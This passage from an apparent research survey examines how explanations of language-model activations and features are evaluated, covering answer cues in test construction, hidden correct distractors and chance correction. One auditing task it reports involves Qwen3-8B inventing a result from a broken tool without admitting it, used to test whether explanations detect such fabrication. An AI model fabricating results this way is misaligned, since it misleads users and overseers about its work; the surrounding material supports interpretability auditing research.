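On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of Zhao and colleagues' system scored 0.625 on gist and 0.623 on detail, while the strongest earlier method scored 0.454 and 0.531. The comparison favours the new system because they trained it with rewards from the same kinds of question and the same judging model as the evaluation uses. More than a third of its outputs were highly repetitive, so a good score doesn't guarantee a readable text.

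An intervention can test claims about a state's role, which questions about the text can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation suggesting that Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" and replaced everything related to rabbits with its mouse equivalent. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the couplet then ended with "mouse" or a word that went with it. Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check for individual claims. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, they recommend marking the claim as unverified. If it does, researchers can use the difference to steer the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

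Even a successful intervention can be interpreted in more than one way. After the edit about penalised even numbers, the model gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation had captured a belief, but Šekrst and Geld think the added vector may simply work like an extra instruction in the prompt.

The auditing tasks of Bazzani and Mossing test whether explanations help someone find out something about the model or its input. There are three:

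- **Latent knowledge.** A judge reads explanations of activations from a document and estimates the author's age group, the author's native language or the period in which the document was written. Documents that state the answer are left out.
- **Hint influence.** Qwen3-8B sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answers wrongly, a judge uses the explanation to decide whether the mark was the reason. Running the question again without the mark supplies the right answer.
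- **Fabrication.** Qwen3-8B has to look something up with a broken tool, and sometimes invents a result without admitting it. A judge checks whether the explanation indicates that the result is made up.

For the first task, Bazzani and Mossing included a comparison that Denamganaï's lineups lack. They asked Qwen3-8B the same questions with the document itself instead of the explanations, using 32 different wordings. For almost every wording, it did better with the explanations. This doesn't show that the explanations are the only way to get the answer, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

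The hint task goes further, because the right answer depends on how the model would have behaved without the hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used similar questions, but asked whether the explanation reported that the marks were on correct options, which anyone could check in the text. Scores on Bazzani and Mossing's version stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suspect the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, even a perfect explanation would do badly on the task.

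## Can the right answer be found without reading the explanation?

In some tests, it can. If the designer builds the distractors differently from the right answers, a listener can use that difference to tell them apart, and a high score is then no evidence that the explanation is good. An explanation-free rule picks an answer using only how the test items were built, not the explanation or the meaning of the texts. In October 2026, Chen found such rules that outscore language models on several public test sets.

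### Marks in the wrong places

The largest set comes from Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests, in which the listener judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. Chen randomly sampled 500 features of GPT-2 small, which had 1,001 stored runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B were the listeners in all but one run.

Neuronpedia crops each activating text around its strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth of 17 tokens in 91.3% of cases. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, so the middle token is nearly always marked. In the non-activating texts, the code marks tokens at random, but it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks keep landing in the same places and almost never in the middle.

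The rule "yes if the middle token has a mark" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which read the explanations, averaged 0.838.

The number of marks is a second cue. Each non-activating text gets as many marks as the average activating text has active tokens, rounded up. But activating texts are marked only on tokens above the 30% threshold, so they have fewer marks (1.9 on average, compared with 3.6 for non-activating texts). Answering "yes" for every text except those with the number of marks given to non-activating texts scores 0.969.

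EleutherAI's original fuzzing test gave correctly and wrongly marked texts the same average number of marks, but the number of marks can still give away the answer. Suppose half of the correctly marked texts have one mark and half have three. Every wrongly marked text then gets two, so a judge can always answer correctly without reading the explanation by saying yes unless there are two marks.

Chen found similar cues in other test data, but the best rule was different each time.

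| Test data | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks differs from that of non-activating texts | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default settings | 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | not stored |

The Gemma data cover only 12 features and 27 runs. Their texts are 127 tokens long with the peak anywhere, so the middle-token rule drops to 0.552. Delphi is EleutherAI's current software. It no longer centres the peak by default, but it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating text, and only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. (Chen also noticed that 10 of each feature's 50 test texts had already been shown to the model that wrote the explanation.)

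One weakness of the main result is that Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the code and infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in non-activating texts were in random places, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would cover the middle token about 21% of the time. The middle-token rule would then score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The rule based on the number of marks would still score 0.969, because it doesn't depend on where they are.

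### How high can such a rule score?

The limit depends on how differently the designer built the right and wrong items. Chen measures this with the total variation distance, TV. For a property such as the number of marks, take each possible value, find the difference between its share of the right items and its share of the wrong ones, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. TV is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they never share a value. Any rule that uses only this property satisfies

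balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

This is because balanced accuracy equals ½(1 + a − b), where a is the share of right items that the rule accepts and b is the share of wrong items that it accepts. The best rule accepts exactly the values that are more common among right items than among wrong ones, which raises a − b to its maximum, TV.

Here is an invented example.

| Number of marks | Share of right items | Share of wrong items | Difference | Best answer |
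|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | no |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | no |

The absolute differences add up to 1, so TV is 0.5 and the limit is 0.75. The rule "yes if there are one or two marks" reaches that limit because it accepts 80% of the right items and rejects 70% of the wrong ones.

The limit applies to yes-or-no answers about one item at a time. In a lineup, a listener can compare candidates, so the same cue can help more. If the listener prefers candidates with fewer marks and breaks ties at random, the lineup AUC in this example is 0.79.

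For the middle-token rule, a − b is how much more often the middle token is marked in activating texts than in the others. A balanced accuracy of 0.979 corresponds to a difference of about 96 percentage points.

The bound is less useful when a researcher estimates TV from a few items. There are 2,380 ways to place four marks on 17 tokens, so two small groups of texts may share no pattern. The estimated TV is then 1, even if the same process placed all the marks. Trying many rules on a small test has a similar problem. With 20 activating texts and five others, the balanced accuracy of coin-flipping has a standard deviation of 0.125, so the best of several useless rules can score well above chance on a single feature. It is safer to choose the rule in advance and average over many features, as Chen did with the main rules.

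A baseline without the key input also needs its own chance level. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines MMStar, a set of questions about images, by running models on the text alone. Some of these text-only answers match the full model's accuracy by luck. In a permutation test, the rate for unrelated answers was 17.0%.

### The order of sequences in OpenAI's neuron data

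Simulation tests can contain a different cue to the right answer. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain neurons of GPT-2 XL and then use each explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons.

Most neurons are rarely active, so random text offers few activations to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that some of the scores therefore come from "top-and-random" sets, which combine the sequences that activate the neuron most strongly with random ones. In the released files, the five strongest sequences come first.

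For 400 of these neurons, Chen predicted an activation of 1 on every token of the first five sequences and 0 everywhere else. The average correlation with the real activations was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

A small example shows how this can work without any knowledge of individual tokens. Suppose the activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 in one sequence and 0, 0, 0, 0 in another. Predicting 1 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second has a correlation of 0.38 with the real values, because the first sequence has a higher average. The ceiling for all predictions that are constant within a sequence is

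η = √(variance between sequence averages / total variance)

with each sequence weighted by its length. Predicting every sequence's true average reaches this ceiling, which is 0.288 on average for the 400 neurons.

GPT-4 had no access to the order of the sequences, so it couldn't have used this cue. But the comparison shows that a correlation of 0.2 on these data is weak evidence that a simulator can identify which tokens activate a neuron.

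The cue also affects how to interpret a comparison of simulators. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. Given GPT-4's explanations, Jev scored 0.197, a lead of 0.037. About 0.027 of the lead came from differences between whole sequences and only 0.010 from differences between tokens within a sequence. A good explanation should help with both, but only the second requires finding the right tokens.

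### Did the language models use the cues?

A cue in the data inflates a score only if the listener uses it, and the fuzzing listeners showed little sign of relying on the middle token. On the first 50 features, three language models each judged 16 texts for which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Two of them answered 14 correctly and the third 15. Sixteen texts are too few to rule out a small effect.

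A more general check is a shuffled-explanation control, in which the researcher keeps the texts and marks but gives the listener an explanation of some other feature. If the listener ignores the explanation and uses a cue, its score should stay high. When Paulo and colleagues ran this kind of control on their fuzzing tests, the median score fell from about 0.76 to 0.51. EleutherAI's listeners in 2024 did so badly on wrongly marked texts that they can't have relied much on the number of marks either.

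It's less clear whether Neuronpedia's listeners used the number of marks. They did better on features where the rule based on that number also did better (rank correlations of about 0.3). This could mean that they used the number, or that the same features are easy for both, such as those active on only one token.

Chen also did not show that the position cue changes which features score highest. In the comparison of 49 features described earlier, where Jev was the scoring model, the features ranked similarly on new texts without the cue. On the stored texts, predicting activity on the middle token alone gives an average correlation of about 0.72, well above Jev's. But Jev's ranking of the features on those texts was closer to its ranking on the new texts than to the ranking by middle-token score (rank correlation 0.51). However, the test was not very sensitive. When Chen applied it to artificial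 scores that mixed the two rankings, it detected a problem only when the weight of the middle-token scores reached 0.6.

Listeners trained on such data are a bigger worry. Chen trained a small network on stored texts from 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature, given its explanation. It scored 0.526 on 100 other features. A copy trained without explanations scored 0.438, 83% as much. On new texts without the position cue, the original network's score fell to 0.193.

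The usual controls would have missed most of the score that is available without the explanation. The first network kept 31% of its score with a shuffled explanation and 12% with a blank one. Its training included no blank explanations, so the unfamiliar input probably disrupted its predictions. Training a separate listener without explanations gives a better measure.

### Cutting the texts at random

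The position cue disappears if the peak is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. To remove the cue, Chen ran GPT-2 small on web pages and cut out texts of 64 tokens. Each of the 49 features normally had five texts around an activating token, cut at a random distance from it, and five random texts.

| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Middle token active | 0.003 |
| Best single position for all features, chosen afterwards | 0.015 |
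| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Jev, real explanation | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real explanation | 0.194 |

Both listeners clearly use the explanations here. The sets still mix activating and random texts, so some of the sequence cue remains, but that cue alone can score at most 0.166. Jev scores 0.331, of which 0.285 comes from differences within sequences. The result for Llama is less certain, because choosing the best position separately for each feature, using the true activations, scores 0.171, and Llama beat this for only 25 of the 49 features.

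Chen had earlier tried to remove the cue by joining four of Neuronpedia's short texts into each passage, but this only moved the cue, because activity still peaked in the middle of each text. Predicting activity at those four points scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476. Cropping can also create a new cue if the researcher leaves out the special token that normally begins a GPT-2 input. The first real token then has an abnormally large activation, and in Chen's check it received a median of 84% of the total feature activation.

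Random cutting does not address the number of marks in fuzzing. Chen proposes giving each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. The marks then have the same distribution in both groups, so TV is 0 and every rule that uses only the marks has an expected balanced accuracy of ½. Nobody has built such a test yet.

Even with matched marks, the marked words could give away the right answer. For a feature that activates on verbs, copied marks will often land on commas or parts of names, and a listener might guess that those texts are wrong without knowing what the feature represents. EleutherAI suggested replacing an activating token with a synonym that does not activate the feature, which would keep the marked words similar.

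### The same problem in language inference

Researchers studying language inference found a similar flaw in 2018. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI dataset, workers used photo captions as premises and wrote a hypothesis for each label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of the SNLI test right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. It could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses worded them differently for each label. They often wrote contradictions by adding a negation or by saying that someone was asleep. For hypotheses that follow from the premise, they used general words,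 such as "animal" in place of "dog". Hypotheses that neither follow from the premise nor contradict it tended to be longer, often because the workers had added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick".

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested models that read only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six of them, the models were more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, a hypothesis-only model reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that read both sentences. The researchers recommended including this baseline whenever results on a natural language inference dataset are reported.

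Unlike Chen, Gururangan and colleagues found signs that the models being tested did use the cues. The best of three inference models was right on 93.4% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but on 72.7% of the items it got wrong. Those models had trained on data with the same cues, as Chen's small network had.

Removing the items that a blind classifier solves does not fully fix the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers delete every contradiction containing "no", the word then indicates one of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels, which is the same idea as matching the marks in fuzzing.

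*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, so hypotheses from different models may share patterns. The same problem could affect lineups in which a language model writes the false explanations. A suitable control is to train a classifier to pick out the original explanation without access to the activation.

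Hard distractors can also contain cues that give away the right answer. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which a model must choose an image's caption over a slightly altered version. Simple programs had altered the captions, producing sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse". On nine of ten tasks, a model that scored captions only on plausibility or grammar, without using the image, beat all 17 image models tested.

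To fix this, they have ChatGPT write more natural distractors, then discard caption pairs until the true caption is no more likely than the false one to get the higher plausibility or grammar score. This removes only the cues that those two scores can detect.

In another retrieval task, each query is an image and a written request for a change, such as "Show three bottles of soft drink". Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, found that for 32% to 84% of queries, depending on the benchmark, at least one of eleven models could put a right image in the top ten using only the image or only the text. On one benchmark, a model given only the text reached 56.7% recall at 10, compared with 70.1% for the full query. When they kept only well-formed queries that no model could solve from the image or the text alone,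 another model's recall fell from 70.1% to 24.1%. Part of that fall comes from selection, because the filter also removes queries that are easy for any model.

Models can sometimes succeed without the key input by reasoning about what is missing, so their success doesn't always indicate a flaw in the data. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave language models the answer options of exam questions but not the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on one set of school science questions. In their written reasoning, several models sometimes used superficial tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled relevant facts or tried to infer the missing question. When they tried to infer it, their guess matched the original question 83% of the time if they chose the right answer and 9% of the time if they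 chose a wrong one.

Something similar could happen in detection, where the listener often sees five texts at once. If three of them are about cooking, a capable listener might guess that those are the activating ones. The cooking theme would be a real pattern in the feature's activations, but the listener could find it however bad the explanation was. Paulo and Belrose showed, using marked texts, that people can find the odd one out without an explanation. Shuffling the explanations might not reveal this problem, because the listener may follow the wrong description and score near chance. A more direct control is to remove the explanation and ask the same listener to guess which texts belong together.

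## What if some distractors are also correct?

A good explanation scores lower when it is also true of some distractors. The number of these hidden correct candidates depends on how the designer filled the pool, and some designers fill it with the results of one of the methods they are comparing. Both problems are familiar in information retrieval.

### Documents that nobody judged

The test collections from TREC, a series of retrieval workshops that began in 1992, rely on the judgment pools described earlier. A pool usually combines each system's top 50 or 100 documents for a topic, or query, and every document outside it counts as irrelevant. For the 50 topics in the TREC-8 collection of 1999, assessors judged 86,830 topic-document pairs, about 0.3% of the total.

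Counting unjudged documents as wrong is reasonable if the pooled systems are good and varied enough to have found most of the relevant ones. But a new system gets no credit for finding relevant documents the others missed. Those documents even lower its score, because they take up places near the top of its list.

Researchers check for this with a leave-out test, which Justin Zobel applied to TREC collections in 1998. For each system that contributed to the pool, they:

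1. find the relevant documents that no other system contributed
2. count these documents as irrelevant
3. recalculate the system's score

The drop estimates how much the system would have lost if it had been submitted after the judging. A stricter version removes the documents that only one research group contributed, since a group's systems tend to return similar results.

*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) lists average score drops of 0.5% to 2.2% for four earlier TREC collections. Researchers considered these collections safe to reuse because changing the assessors can alter scores by as much. Two cross-language search collections had larger average drops, of 6.3% and 8.0%.

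They then describe a collection of 1,033,461 news articles in which one system was affected far more. Fifty systems had each contributed their top 55 documents per topic, and this one supplied about 405 relevant documents that no other system had found. Its mean average precision was 0.266, slightly above the median, but would have been 0.202 without those documents, a drop of 24%. The next largest drop was 12%, and all the others were 8% or less.

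Most systems gave a lot of weight to the words in a topic's title, but this one built its queries from the 250 terms that occurred most often in documents already judged relevant to the same topic in an older collection. It could therefore find relevant articles that hardly used the title words. On average, a title word appeared in 53% of the relevant documents that only this system found, compared with 72% of all known relevant documents in the collection.

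Buckley and colleagues blame the size of the collection. It had twice as many documents as the older one, so more documents contained the title words, and those documents filled the top 55 places. Other relevant documents ranked lower, so nobody judged them.

The leave-out test can't reveal relevant documents that every system missed. In two TREC collections of 25 million web pages, a title word appeared in about 90% of the known relevant documents, and most of the pooled systems had searched for title words. The average drop in the leave-out test was only 3.9% for the second collection, but Buckley and colleagues expect the judgments to be unfair to any system that searches differently.

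### Were old judgments fair to newer systems?

Neural retrieval models, for example, search differently because they can match texts that have no words in common. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested three of them on TREC-8, along with two versions of BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. They merged the top 50 documents from these five runs with those from 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool. Assessors then judged the 3,842 new documents.

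Only 158 of these, or 4%, were relevant. Voorhees and colleagues ranked all 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the expanded ones, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was above 0.99.

The neural models were not very strong, however. They had been trained on other data, and two of the three scored below plain BM25. Better models might have found more unjudged relevant documents, although Voorhees and colleagues doubt that any system would find enough of them, and rank them high enough, to be scored unfairly.

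A collection can also miss many relevant documents and still rank systems well. Of TREC-8's 4,728 relevant documents, 1,131 were found only by people searching by hand. After these were deleted, adding the new pools recovered fewer than 100 of them, yet tau for mean average precision was still 0.98. The automatic systems had nearly all missed the same documents, so the loss hardly changed their order.

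A smaller pool can make the results much worse. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues, 2020) used 43 queries for which assessors had judged the top ten results of both neural and traditional systems. The researchers repeatedly built a pool from half of the systems of one type and used it to rank systems that had not contributed. The table uses Kendall's tau to show how well the resulting rankings of neural systems agreed with those from the full judgments.

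| Task and metric | Pool from traditional systems | Pool from other neural systems |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, NDCG at 10 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Documents, mean reciprocal rank | −0.12 | 0.64 |
| Passages, NDCG at 10 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Passages, mean reciprocal rank | 0.00 | 0.81 |

With traditional pools, ranking the neural systems by mean reciprocal rank was no better than ordering them at random. This metric depends only on the first relevant result, so a single unjudged document at the top can change a query's score a lot. Part of the difference may be due to the number of systems, since each task had only 11 traditional runs and more than twice as many neural ones.

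Voorhees and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the quality of the pools. TREC-8 pooled the top 100 documents from 71 varied runs, some of which came from people searching by hand. Tests of explanations usually have much less protection than either collection, because nobody judges any of the distractors.

Language models now make it practical to judge every result. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to judge the top 100 documents from each of 11 retrieval systems on four datasets. It then runs a leave-out test for each of six model families, in which documents that only that family found count as irrelevant.

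| Dataset | Pairs of systems in the wrong order | Largest loss in NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 0.008 |

The families' results overlapped more on Natural Questions, so leaving out one family removed less. Judging the missing documents corrected all 19 errors. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the errors appear to be defined as differences from the ranking with every document judged. The judge can also be wrong. NDCG rankings based on its judgments had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.95 with those based on human judgments.

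### Hard distractors that turned out to be relevant

The best-known measurements of unlabeled correct candidates come from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages and about half a million search questions used to train retrieval models. According to *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022), annotators looked at only the top ten passages from one existing system at Bing and marked the relevant ones, an average of 1.1 per question.

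Training a retrieval model also requires wrong passages, and researchers often use the highest-ranked passages not marked as relevant. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) checked such passages by hand and found that about 70% of them were relevant.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later checked many more questions in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*. They used GPT-4o mini to look for relevant passages among each question's roughly 25 hard distractors, and GPT-4o to confirm them. By their counts, 326,301 of 485,823 questions (67%) had at least one relevant distractor, although their text gives 56%.

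The 67% is a share of questions, while the earlier 70% is a share of passages. Across all the datasets that Thakur and colleagues checked, 58% of affected questions had a single relevant distractor and 19% had two. MS MARCO supplied over 90% of the cases, so these figures imply that only about 4% to 7% of its distractors were relevant. The rate was probably higher in the earlier check because it covered only top-ranked passages, though the judges may also have applied different standards.

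The problem is much more common in some datasets than in others. In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, Thakur and colleagues found relevant distractors for only about 6% of questions.

The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes filtering as the most direct remedy. Qu and colleagues trained a slower, more accurate model and kept only distractors that it rejected with high confidence. More recent work, such as *ARHN* (2026), uses language models to relabel distractors. A confidence filter suits training, but it makes a test easier. Along with some hidden correct candidates, it removes wrong ones that the filtering model is unsure about, which are likely to be among the hardest.

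### The best score a perfect explanation can get

Suppose an explanation fits the source and d distractors equally well, and no other candidate fits at all. A perfect listener narrows the choice to d + 1 candidates but can't go further, so if it breaks ties at random,

highest expected top-1 accuracy = 1/(d + 1)

Always preferring one of the tied candidates doesn't help on average. If six features have the same explanation, a listener with a fixed preference picks the same feature all six times and is right once.

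Correct distractors lower the lineup AUC much less. At best, the source outranks all K − d distractors that don't fit and, on average, half of the d that do, so the highest expected AUC is 1 − d/(2K).

For example, suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 features and five of them are near-duplicates of the source, so any true explanation of the source is equally true of them. A random sample of 99 distractors contains on average 99 × 5/16,383 ≈ 0.03 of these near-duplicates, while the 99 nearest neighbours contain all five.

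| Distractors | Near-duplicates in the pool | Highest top-1 accuracy | Highest lineup AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 random features | 0.03 on average | 0.985 | 0.9998 |
| 9 nearest neighbours | 5 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 99 nearest neighbours | 5 | 0.17 | 0.975 |
| All 16,383 other features | 5 | 0.17 | 0.9998 |

Switching from random distractors to nearest neighbours can therefore reduce top-1 accuracy from 98.5% to 17%, even if the explanation is perfect. Ranking the whole dictionary avoids the sampling bias described earlier, but accuracy is still capped at 17%.

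If d varies between tests, the ceiling is the average of 1/(d + 1). Based on the counts from Thakur and colleagues, a perfect retrieval model would rank a marked passage above all the distractors only about 60% of the time on the MS MARCO questions.

Lineups of explanations can have the same problem. Denamganaï had a language model make single claims false, but a second check confirmed a change in meaning in only 48% of the rewrites. If the other 52% were all still true and nobody had removed them, a lineup with eight rewrites would have contained about four correct candidates besides the original, and a perfect listener would have chosen the original only 21% of the time.

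A low ceiling is sometimes fair to the explanation. "The word stop" also fits many features that a better explanation would exclude, such as a feature active only on bus stops, and an explanation that is too vague should lose points. But with true near-duplicates, even the best possible explanation gets 1/(d + 1), so the lost points don't reflect its quality.

### How common are near-duplicate features?

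The five near-duplicates in the example are invented, but real autoencoders also have features with nearly the same decoder direction. Zhang and Wang (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026) looked for such features in more than 600 autoencoders and counted two as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was above 0.7.

Redundancy was most common among dominant features, which account for the largest share of total activation. In the median autoencoder, features in the top quarter by dominance had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. In autoencoders with the standard design, 26% of the ten most dominant features had a redundant partner within that top quarter. A test that selects the most active features is therefore likely to include more duplicates than one that selects at random.

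Features with similar decoder directions tend to have similar explanations, but the rank correlation is only 0.42. One reason is that the decoder direction determines what a feature adds to the rebuilt activation, while the encoder determines when the feature is active. Zhang and Wang found that in 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions, the two features were active at mostly different positions. In another 15.3%, one feature was active mostly where the other was too.

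One of their examples comes from an autoencoder for Pythia-160M. One feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, but in a sample where the first feature was active 316 times and the second 57 times, they were active together only seven times. Adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in almost the same way (the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.94).

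Two features can be duplicates for one kind of explanation but not for another. Suppose only one of them is active on the word "the". The explanation "active on the word 'the'" is then true of only that feature, so a detection test can fairly use texts that activate the other as distractors. But a description of how the feature changes the model's next word could be true of both. If so, a test that uses the other feature's description as a distractor has a second correct answer that it scores as wrong.

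Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three measures of similarity between features. One uses decoder directions, one uses the change in the model's output when a researcher removes each feature's contribution, and one uses the activations themselves:

activation similarity = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²])

where h₁ and h₂ are the two features' activations on the same input. They prove that decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, and the other way round, even if the autoencoders reconstruct every activation exactly.

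Their model of feature splitting shows how much the choice of similarity measure matters. One autoencoder has a single general feature, and another divides the same inputs among several narrower features with the same decoder direction. If a narrower feature takes over a share s of the general feature's energy (its average squared activation), the activation similarity between the two is √s. With four narrower features of equal share, each has an activation similarity of 0.5 to the general feature and 0 to the other three. A rule that removes distractors with a similarity above 0.7 would treat all four as duplicates if it used decoder similarity, but would remove none of them if it used activation similarity.

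A specific explanation can sometimes distinguish the parts of a split feature, so the parts are not necessarily all correct candidates. If four parts respond to colour words in descriptions of clothes, animals, food and buildings respectively, "colour words" fits all four, but "colour words in descriptions of clothes" fits only one. If nobody can describe how the parts differ, retrieval accuracy is capped at 1/4 for every explanation.

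Absorption, which Suvorikova and colleagues also model, creates a different problem. A general feature is inactive on some of its inputs because a more specific feature represents them instead. For example, a feature for animals might be inactive on dogs because a separate dog feature represents both "dog" and "animal". A detection test would then count a text about dogs as a distractor for the explanation "animals". A listener that matches the text to this explanation loses credit, though arguably the explanation should have mentioned the exception. A search for hard distractors is also likely to find texts about dogs.

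### Pools built from one method's results

Training-data attribution is the task of finding the training examples responsible for a model's output. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, created a benchmark for factual statements. Scoring every training example took too much compute for most methods, so they gave each query a candidate pool with:

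- all the training examples labelled as stating the fact
- the top 100 results from BM25
- 100 random examples with the same answer
- 100 other random examples

BM25 was also one of the methods compared. The pool contains the wrong answers that BM25 ranks highest, so BM25 gets the same reciprocal rank as in a search of all the training data. The pool may lack the wrong answers that the other methods would rank highest, so their scores are upper bounds, as Akyürek and colleagues point out.

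On real facts, the conclusion still held. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the best combination of methods that use the language model, and a full search could only have increased BM25's lead.

On invented facts, BM25 scored 0.88 and TracIn, which compares how two examples would change the model's weights, scored 1.00. These scores don't show which method is better, because TracIn might have scored lower against the distractors that are hardest for it.

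A method that contributes distractors to a candidate pool is at a disadvantage if the pool already contains every labelled right answer, because the distractors are its own likely mistakes. This is the opposite of the bias in judgment pools, where a search system benefits from contributing because assessors then judge the relevant documents that only it found. A test of explanations would likewise put a method at a disadvantage if a researcher used that method's listener to select hard distractors and then tested it and another method on them.

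Small pools can also hide how badly a method does in a full search. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested TRAK, another method based on weight changes. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with about 300 distractors per query and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

Hidden correct candidates are hard to avoid in this task because a model can learn a fact from a text that never states it. Akyürek and colleagues give the example that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu, but their labels mostly cover only direct statements. Chang and colleagues had no labels for web pages, so they used a model to decide whether a passage supported a fact. When they checked samples of its decisions by hand, they found a false negative rate of 11%.

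Whether a distractor is correct also depends on how the evaluation defines a correct answer. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while their own method was better at finding passages that make the model more likely to predict it. Some of these influential passages only supported general patterns, such as which names are common. They are distractors if a correct answer has to state the fact, but may be correct if it only has to influence the prediction.

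Inventing the facts is one way to know all the right answers. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on made-up facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so only the documents they wrote about a fact could have taught it to the model. They varied the number of documents per fact and added distractors that had the same format as the queries but concerned other functions.

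The metric was the share of a fact's N documents that a method placed in its top N. When N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the score of EK-FAC, a related method, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Correct documents being counted as wrong can't explain the fall, because the metric counts all N documents as correct. If it had counted only one of the 50 as correct, a perfect method would have ranked that document first 2% of the time. Adding the distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

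BM25 did well throughout because the documents and queries shared the made-up function names. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier tests favoured methods that match words, as BM25 does, and they paraphrased texts to reduce the overlap. Yu and colleagues point out that benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so the published scores don't show why BM25 wins on some and loses on others.

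## Which corrections make scores from different pools comparable?

No formula makes scores comparable across every kind of pool, but several remove the effect of pool size or lucky guesses. They are most useful for published results, where readers know the score and pool size but not the individual ranks. The 95.7% top-1 accuracy among 1,000 activations in Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* and the 95.0% among 40 in Denamganaï's experiment, both discussed earlier, make a good test case.

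### Chance-corrected accuracy

Suppose a listener knows the answer in a share κ of tests and guesses in the rest. With a chance level of c, its score is s = κ + (1 − κ)c. Solving for κ gives the chance-corrected score:

κ = (s − c)/(1 − c)

Chance-corrected accuracy, calculated as (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n) for a pool of n candidates, is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The correction matters most in small pools. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two candidates, 0.50 with five and 0.596 with 100.

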